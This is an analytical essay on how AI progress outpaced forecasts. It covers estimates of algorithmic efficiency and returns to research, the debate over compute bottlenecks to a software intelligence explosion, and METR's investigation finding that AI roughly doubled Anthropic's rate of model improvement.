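In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that people had mostly expected too little of AI, although critics of the benchmarks often suggest that people expect too much. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were generally a little too optimistic. Allowing six to 18 months for their six-month predictions would have produced good forecasts.

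| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
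| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both benchmarks in the table, so the typical error was larger than his.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given only a 7 percent chance of anything like that by the end of 2027.

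*AI 2027* was among the more accurate forecasts, though many readers took it for an extreme scenario. Its authors later judged that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as they had described. This seems to conflict with Naam's estimate that the scenario overstated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100, but a forecast can be roughly right about revenue and benchmarks while greatly overestimating AI's capacity for unsupervised work.

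Todd traces his own errors to two causes. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted a pace between the old one and the new one. The new pace continued. He also underestimated small gains on hard benchmarks. A rise from 2 to 4 percent doubles the number of problems solved, just as a rise from 10 to 20 percent does, though it looks trivial. If the score kept doubling at a steady pace while scores are low, it would reach 8 percent next, but someone who expected equal steps in percentage points would have predicted 6.

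Forecasts of the time horizon can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, by a researcher at METR, describes a January 2026 forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The next month, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once, and the researcher raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. The horizon measured in November was 27 hours, close to the original forecast, but the tasks were harder than those the forecast covered, so the result doesn't show which forecast was better.

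The same researcher doubts that hours will remain a good measure of difficulty. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one small fault, but a team can split a month-long software project into parts and build them at the same time. Many year-long projects may be little more than collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. An AI system that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could then make progress on much larger projects by dividing them up, and its measured horizon would rise sharply with little change in underlying ability. The researcher expects this to work only partly, because planning how to divide a six-month project might take two months.

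Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no big effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd agreed at the time. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

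## Efficiency gains and the returns to AI research

Rising test scores don't show how much of the progress came from better methods, the only source of progress a software intelligence explosion could rely on. Whether those methods would improve faster and faster depends on how much more efficient they have made AI so far and how much research each gain has required.

### Training, running and capability

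Better methods can reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, or the computing power a finished model needs to produce an answer of a given quality. They can also raise capability, so that the best models do things no earlier model could do, however much computing power it used.

Developers can make a model's answers cheaper by spending more on training. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that developers can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by using 10 to 100 times as much computing power to train it. A fall in the price of answers therefore doesn't show that training has become more efficient.

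### Training efficiency

For several years the standard estimate came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and attributed any improvement not explained by extra computing power and data to better algorithms. They estimated that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

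In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced this gain. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computing power each improvement saved. Most saved less than half. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76 times, still hundreds of times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

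Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that save more as models get bigger. The most important is the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the two curves to the training budgets of 2023 gave a gap of 352 times. Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's multiplied the gain by another 3.7, and everything that didn't depend on scale multiplied it by only 2.6. The total was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope of either curve would greatly change the total.

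If this is right, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year. But they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so their advantage over those doesn't grow. Nobody invents anything new during the series, and the apparent progress comes entirely from using more computing power. In a software explosion, computing power would be fixed, so gains of this kind would stop.

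Estimates based on broader abilities are higher. Epoch AI compared its capabilities index with the computing power used to train the best models, and concluded that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. That figure can include improvements made after the main stage of training, which the older study left out.

### The price of a given score

The cost of running a model is easier to observe, because companies publish prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models.

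Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and part from competition. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to cost because anyone can download and run them. After dividing out hardware improvements, they found a gain of about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on each answer.

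Epoch AI's newer estimate shows faster gains. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of OpenAI's o3, which could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, so the example is far from typical of the 13-fold trend.

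| What gets cheaper | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training to a fixed level of text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Training, compared with an LSTM at growing scale | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Training, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold |
| Training to a fixed score on Epoch AI's index | Not stated | 6-fold |
| Running a model to get a fixed score, all causes | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
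| Running a model to get a fixed score, algorithms only | 2024–2025 | About 3-fold |
| Running a model to get a fixed score, all causes | Since 2023 | 13-fold |

Much of the disagreement about how fast prices fall comes from how long ago a model first reached the score being priced. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that in Epoch AI's data the cost of a score falls by an average of 66 percent a quarter (75-fold a year) just after a model first reaches it, but by 32 percent a quarter (5-fold a year) two years later. Companies may be able to charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, though Epoch AI didn't test this. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar spread, from 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond to 1.7-fold for the lowest.

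An older Epoch AI analysis reported that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. It used the price per token, which makes reasoning models look cheaper than they are because they use so many tokens. A weakness of all the price studies is that developers may train models specifically for well-known benchmarks, so the cost of a given score can fall faster than the cost of useful work.

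### What r measures

Researchers can estimate r, the doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort, from two growth rates. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady percentage rates, cumulative effort grows as fast as yearly effort, and the calculation is simple:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies grows 2.4-fold. The growth rates are the natural logarithms of these yearly gains, 0.92 and 0.86, so r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. This means each doubling of research effort has produced slightly more than one doubling of efficiency.

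The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the price data for open-weight models, because an AI company's supply of automated researchers depends on the cost of running them. The 2024 language model study, a study of computer vision, and the scale-independent gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* share the other half equally. Each estimate used alone would give an r of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10, in that order.

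The result also depends on what counts as research effort. If experiments run on AI chips count alongside staff, effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year, and r falls from 1.07 to 0.80. Better data on efficiency wouldn't settle which value of r is right, because the two values rest on different assumptions about whether extra computing power or extra people produced the past gains.

Other researchers have estimated r for several kinds of software. Tadepalli lists results from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho for chess programs, and from Ho and Whitfill for language and vision models. Tadepalli also lists results from Davidson and Houlden, whose model of a software explosion uses evidence from computer vision. Eth and Davidson give only a range, based on several fields.

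| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden (2025) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill (2025) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill (2025) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields | Eth and Davidson (2025) | None | 1–4 |

The ranges for chess and computer vision include values on both sides of 1, the threshold for acceleration. Language models, the most relevant case, have the highest central estimate. But their efficiency gains are also the ones that may have depended on growing computing power, in which case the estimate would overstate r for a software explosion.

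### Tadepalli's two conditions

The usual models treat research labor as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. An alternative model divides research into many tasks, each necessary to some degree. In this model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

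An explosion requires both the range of research tasks AI can do and its speed at them to improve fast enough. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks at unlimited speed but never learns the rest. People can all move to the remaining tenth, so if the tasks can't substitute for one another, research output rises tenfold and then levels off. With the moderate substitutability that Tadepalli assumes, output could rise about 370-fold before levelling off.

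Gains in capability alone also fail to sustain faster research, but for a different reason. If the available chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers, an AI system that learns more tasks has to divide that capacity among them all. Research speeds up at first because fewer tasks wait for people. But the number of automated researchers grows only if each one needs less computing power, and without that growth, research slows down as good ideas get harder to find.

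Efficiency returns are the r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The calculation combines five numbers:

- The time horizon grows at 1.93 a year in logarithmic terms, which is a doubling every 131 days.
- Software accounts for 46 percent of that growth, and extra computing power for the rest.
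- Long tasks become rarer at a rate of 1.31, which means that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work.
- The substitutability of tasks is 0.61, on a scale where 0 means that one task can't make up for another at all.
- Research staff grows at 0.86 a year.

Capability returns are then (1.93 × 0.46 × 1.31) / ((1 – 0.61) × 0.86), or 3.45 using unrounded inputs, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate is well above 1, but the 1.31 is weakly supported because it comes from the 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour would lower it to 0.52 and capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks are also tidier than most AI research, so the estimate may overstate how fast AI is taking over that research.

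Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn at random from a plausible range for each input.

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations, and its growth rate mattered more than all the other inputs combined. The model produced an explosion in 85 percent of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

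The 49 percent is the share of simulations that met both conditions, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. It depends on how Tadepalli chose the ranges and weighted the sources. If all the weight had gone to the price data, for example, efficiency returns would have exceeded 1 in about three-quarters of simulations instead of 56 percent. The simulations also vary only the model's inputs, so they don't account for factors the model leaves out. One is a shortage of chips for experiments, which would make an explosion less likely. Others are complete automation of research and AI systems with better scientific judgment than any person, either of which would make an explosion more likely.

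### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If a company suddenly gained a million automated researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments to run. According to the compute-bottleneck objection, this shortage of compute could prevent a software explosion even if r is well above 1.

The dispute is over how far thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies increase computing power per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a lack of chips, and an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. If it is below 1, research effort has an upper limit no matter how many automated researchers there are. An explosion would then require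 ideas to get easier to find as research goes on, in which case human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 with one method and –0.10 with another. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

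The two methods use the same data but differ in what counts as an experiment. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that they were replacing labor with computing. But the largest models also grew. If useful experiments have to be nearly as big as the latest model, the price of each one rose faster than wages. Companies paid for them anyway, which suggests that labor was no substitute.

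Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold. The second estimate has a more basic problem, because Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on computing power for research and assumed that it was always a third of the computing power for training. The same training figures therefore appear on both sides of the equation, and the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs used only 10 percent of the computing power for research and development.

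One reply to the objection is that better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, design better tests and extrapolate from small models, as Marin did when it forecast the loss of its largest training run. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed ability to extrapolate makes no difference to their conditions, so for this reply to work, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. The Transformer's advantage was modest at small sizes, and a researcher who tested only one size might have missed its importance. But Gundlach and colleagues tested networks of different sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, and found that the advantage grows with scale.

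Another reply is that the upper limit may still be very high. Suppose thinking and computing power start out equally important in Whitfill and Wu's model, and the supply of automated researchers becomes unlimited. Research effort could at most double if the elasticity is 0.5, but could grow about 500-fold if it is 0.9. If the elasticity is below 1, the model doesn't allow an endless explosion, but AI progress could still become many times faster before it reached the limit.

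The objection is plausible but unproven, and AI companies could test it directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving some research teams extra staff and others extra computing power, then comparing their progress. A cheaper version would ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as much of each.

### The loop through capability

Cunningham and colleagues also write their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in terms of r, which must exceed 1 when multiplied by the gain in capability from each increase in efficiency and by the increase in research effort from each gain in capability. They set r at about 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research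 effort, which gives their threshold of roughly 15 percent a point. They estimate that each point has so far raised research effort by 9 percent, based on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain over a period when Claude models rose 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

The conclusion that the loop is below the threshold depends heavily on r. If r were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, instead of 1, the threshold would be about 8 percent per point, and 9 percent would exceed it.

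Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even cutting that process's computing needs to zero would only double overall efficiency. AI systems might also get much better at the kinds of optimization that speed up AI research without improving as much at other work. Growing revenue could keep progress going by paying for more chips and data, but that would no longer be a software explosion.

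### How fast r would make it go

An r above 1 means that progress speeds up, and how much it speeds up depends heavily on the size of r. Suppose AI does all the research without duplicating any work. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 4 percent less time than the one before if r is 1.07, and 28 percent less if r is 1.89.

The table shows how many doublings it would take to reach a pace of one doubling a day.

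| r | Starting at one doubling every 9 months | Starting 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 124 | 73 |
| 1.2 | 49 | 29 |
| 1.89 | 17 | 10 |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill guessed that software efficiency could double about 40 times before reaching physical limits. Starting from the slower initial doubling time, those 40 doublings would take about 14 years if r is 1.07, and even the last would take more than six weeks. If r is 1.89, efficiency would be doubling daily after 17 doublings, less than three years from the start. The published estimates of r therefore allow both an acceleration that people would hardly notice for years and one too fast for anyone to respond to effectively.

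These figures assume that r stays constant and that each improvement takes effect immediately. Ord expects any such speedup to end once generation times can't get any shorter. The starting speed also matters, and r doesn't determine it.

Efficiency is also different from intelligence. A model that becomes a thousand times cheaper to run still gets the same score on an IQ test. Developers could put the savings into training a better model. At about 4.5 points per doubling, four or five doublings would cover the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

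## How far AI already speeds up AI research

Estimates of r rely mostly on data from years when people did nearly all the research. AI systems now do much of the work at the companies that build them, so investigators can look directly for a speedup in research. METR made the most thorough attempt, at Anthropic in late 2026.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A METR team spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic, between mid-August and late October, and put in roughly as much work as 2.5 full-time employees would have, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude during the work.

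METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) reports that most of the METR team judged Anthropic to be improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR had reasons to expect a smaller speedup, because research tends to get harder and depends on a growing supply of computing power.

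The main evidence that METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reports that the data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included these newer models.

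A company can also speed up by adding computing power faster than before, but METR was confident that this wasn't the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, and the 80 percent refers to the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The timing gives some support to the AI explanation. Rodriguez points out in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that the trend steepened around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code for hours without help.

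Claude mostly worked as an assistant to human researchers. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But staff described early signs of independent work in several parts of training.

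METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training data, or computing power for training or experiments would stop progress within 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

Anthropic's safety rules call for stronger security and monitoring once AI "dramatically" accelerates the company's research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

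In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's reviewers agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

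### How far to trust the estimate

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Zvi notes that the full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version. McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speedup would expose commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it. The 80 percent figure is the hardest to check, because the public version leaves out most of the reasoning behind it.

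The published scores are consistent with a smaller speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR says the figure may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

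The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of alternative versions of METR's graph, shows the company's index now rising about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times the old rate of about 15 points. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year, the speedup would be only 1.45-fold.

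Part of the rise may also be a one-time jump from the unusually large Mythos models. Rodriguez reports that Ord, after allowing for this jump, estimates that scores are rising about 1.4 times as fast as before. One of dprkay's graphs combines a jump with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

The blogger nostalgebraist questions whether AI caused the change (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted, but this doesn't refute the explanation, since OpenAI's lasted too. A second doubling at Anthropic without a new training method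 would be much harder to explain.

Naam cites another rival explanation. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could account for much of the acceleration. The finding that METR states with confidence covers only one of those inputs, the computing power used for training.

METR's estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated real improvement. For example, Rodriguez notes that scores on mathematics tests are rising hardly any faster than before, though AI has begun to solve Millennium Prize problems. But the index consists largely of tasks whose answers a computer can check, and progress on messier work may be slower. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced after testing it against public data.

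Most readings of the scores give a speedup of at least 1.4-fold, so we can be fairly confident that Anthropic has accelerated. The public evidence on how much of that acceleration came from AI is much weaker. Rodriguez passes on a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says that the scores were just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic didn't redact, not the main reason for METR's conclusion.

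### What Anthropic and its rivals measure

Anthropic publishes several measures of its own. Most come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the share of research led by Claude comes from a September 2026 company post.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Level of 2024 | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 |
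| Share of research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Claude's next research step beats the researcher's | 51% of cases in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 |
| Speedup of a small training program | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 |

Claude's share of Anthropic's code has since passed 90 percent, according to *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times, 2026). That share doesn't measure how much faster the work goes, because Anthropic would be no faster if Claude wrote every line at the speed of a human programmer.

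The amount of code is a better sign of speed, but Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In its October securities filing, the company put third-quarter code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level. That is more than a fivefold rise in one quarter, and no measure of model progress rose nearly as much.

The share of work led by Claude is the measure closest to what Good had in mind. Anthropic based it on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work. Claude may also lead the easier projects, so leading a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily mean contributing a quarter of the progress.

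To test research judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a bad next step. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. A score of 64 percent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because these were all moments when they had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The test is more useful for comparing one model with the next.

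In the speed test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude has made it 52 times as fast, so it is clearly superhuman at this task, but the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns against treating the result as a speedup of real training.

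Claude has also handled a whole research project. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, though people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

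Other companies report a similar trend, but at different levels. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeds on 76 percent of its most open-ended tasks, about twice the rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of four to eight hours, but the two rates can't be compared directly because the companies sort tasks differently. OpenAI's target date for an AI researcher that can advance the field is March 2028, which suggests that it doesn't regard its current agents as a replacement for its staff.

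### Why more code doesn't bring equally fast progress

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: five writing code, three waiting for experiments to run, and two deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If an AI system makes the coding 12 times as fast, the coding takes about two working days, and the other five weeks don't change. The project now takes 5.4 weeks, so the researcher is 1.85 times as fast overall.

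Even instant coding would only double the speed. To finish the project four times as fast, in two and a half weeks, the researcher would also have to halve the time spent on experiments and decisions. The parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

The amount of code can rise much more than this. While experiments run, the researcher might ask the AI system for new charts, tools and tests that nobody would have bothered with before. The project would then produce many times as much code but finish no sooner. Anthropic describes a real case from April 2026, in which Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but without Claude nobody would have spent four years on them.

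Handing work from one person to another also limits how much a company can speed up. If its engineers write 100 changes a week and its reviewers can check 150, an eightfold increase in writing raises the number of approved changes by only half. Human code review has become one of Anthropic's bottlenecks, and the company now has Claude check every proposed change as well. By Anthropic's own analysis, that check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

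Kwa (2026) tried to estimate from the eightfold rise in code how much a researcher's total output had grown. Under standard economic assumptions, every model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled it. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if much of the new code is for low-priority work. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

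Doubling each researcher's output also wouldn't double the whole company's pace, because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, they share a limited number of chips, and good ideas get harder to find. This makes METR's result more surprising. If AI nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have considerably more than doubled individual researchers' output, or helped them use their chips better.

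### What people report and what trials measure

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls in October 2026, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure for an earlier model a few months before. In March, the median estimate from 130 research employees was about four times for Claude Mythos Preview.

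METR called the October polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly for its small sample and how it framed the questions. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research post, recommends asking employees who have thought carefully about what a number like 4x means, even if they aren't a representative sample.

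There is experimental evidence that people misjudge these gains. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the procedure:

1. The programmers chose 246 real tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which they expected to take an hour or two.
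2. They predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.
4. They recorded their screens as they worked and reported the time each task took.
5. After the tasks with AI, they estimated how much time it had saved.

Programmers in one study took 19 percent longer to finish tasks with AI, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

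The slowdown result is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and METR (2025) described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. METR (2026) published an update in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025. Programmers who returned from the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 percent less time. METR thought both figures were unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where it would have helped them most.

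Self-reports may still be inflated, as they were in the trial, where programmers overestimated their own speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce a reported 12-fold gain to eightfold, so it can't explain most of the difference between the polls and a doubled pace. Bottlenecks and the kind of extra work that AI makes easy probably explain more of it.

In a May survey, METR (2026) tried to separate these effects by asking about both speed and value. Someone who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is working ten times as fast, but if only two of the charts are useful to the team, the value of their work has at most doubled.

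### What a doubled pace means per day

At 29 points a year, Anthropic's index rises by about 0.08 points a day, compared with 0.04 before the acceleration. A 300-point gain would take just over ten years instead of about twenty. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon, so the horizon now doubles about every 63 days instead of every 120, and grows by 1.1 percent a day instead of 0.6.

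A machine that gained 300 points in a day would be improving nearly 3,800 times as fast as Anthropic's models are now. To reach that speed, the current pace would have to double about 12 more times. Rodriguez describes how that might begin if the speedup keeps growing, with two years of progress taking six months, the next two years' worth taking three months, and the next taking six weeks. If the halving continued forever, all the steps together would take one year. But a full training run took about three months in 2025, and the third step would have to be finished in half that time. Anthropic would need much shorter training runs, or large gains from changes that don't require a new run.

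Further acceleration also depends on each link in the loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three:

- A more capable model has to supply more research labor. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labor.
- More labor has to produce more research, even if the number of chips stays the same. A doubled pace rules out the most pessimistic views about chip shortages, in his opinion, but a shortage could still slow things down later.
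- More research has to produce another rise in capability. Davidson is slightly more optimistic about this link than before, since reinforcement learning made progress easier than expected.

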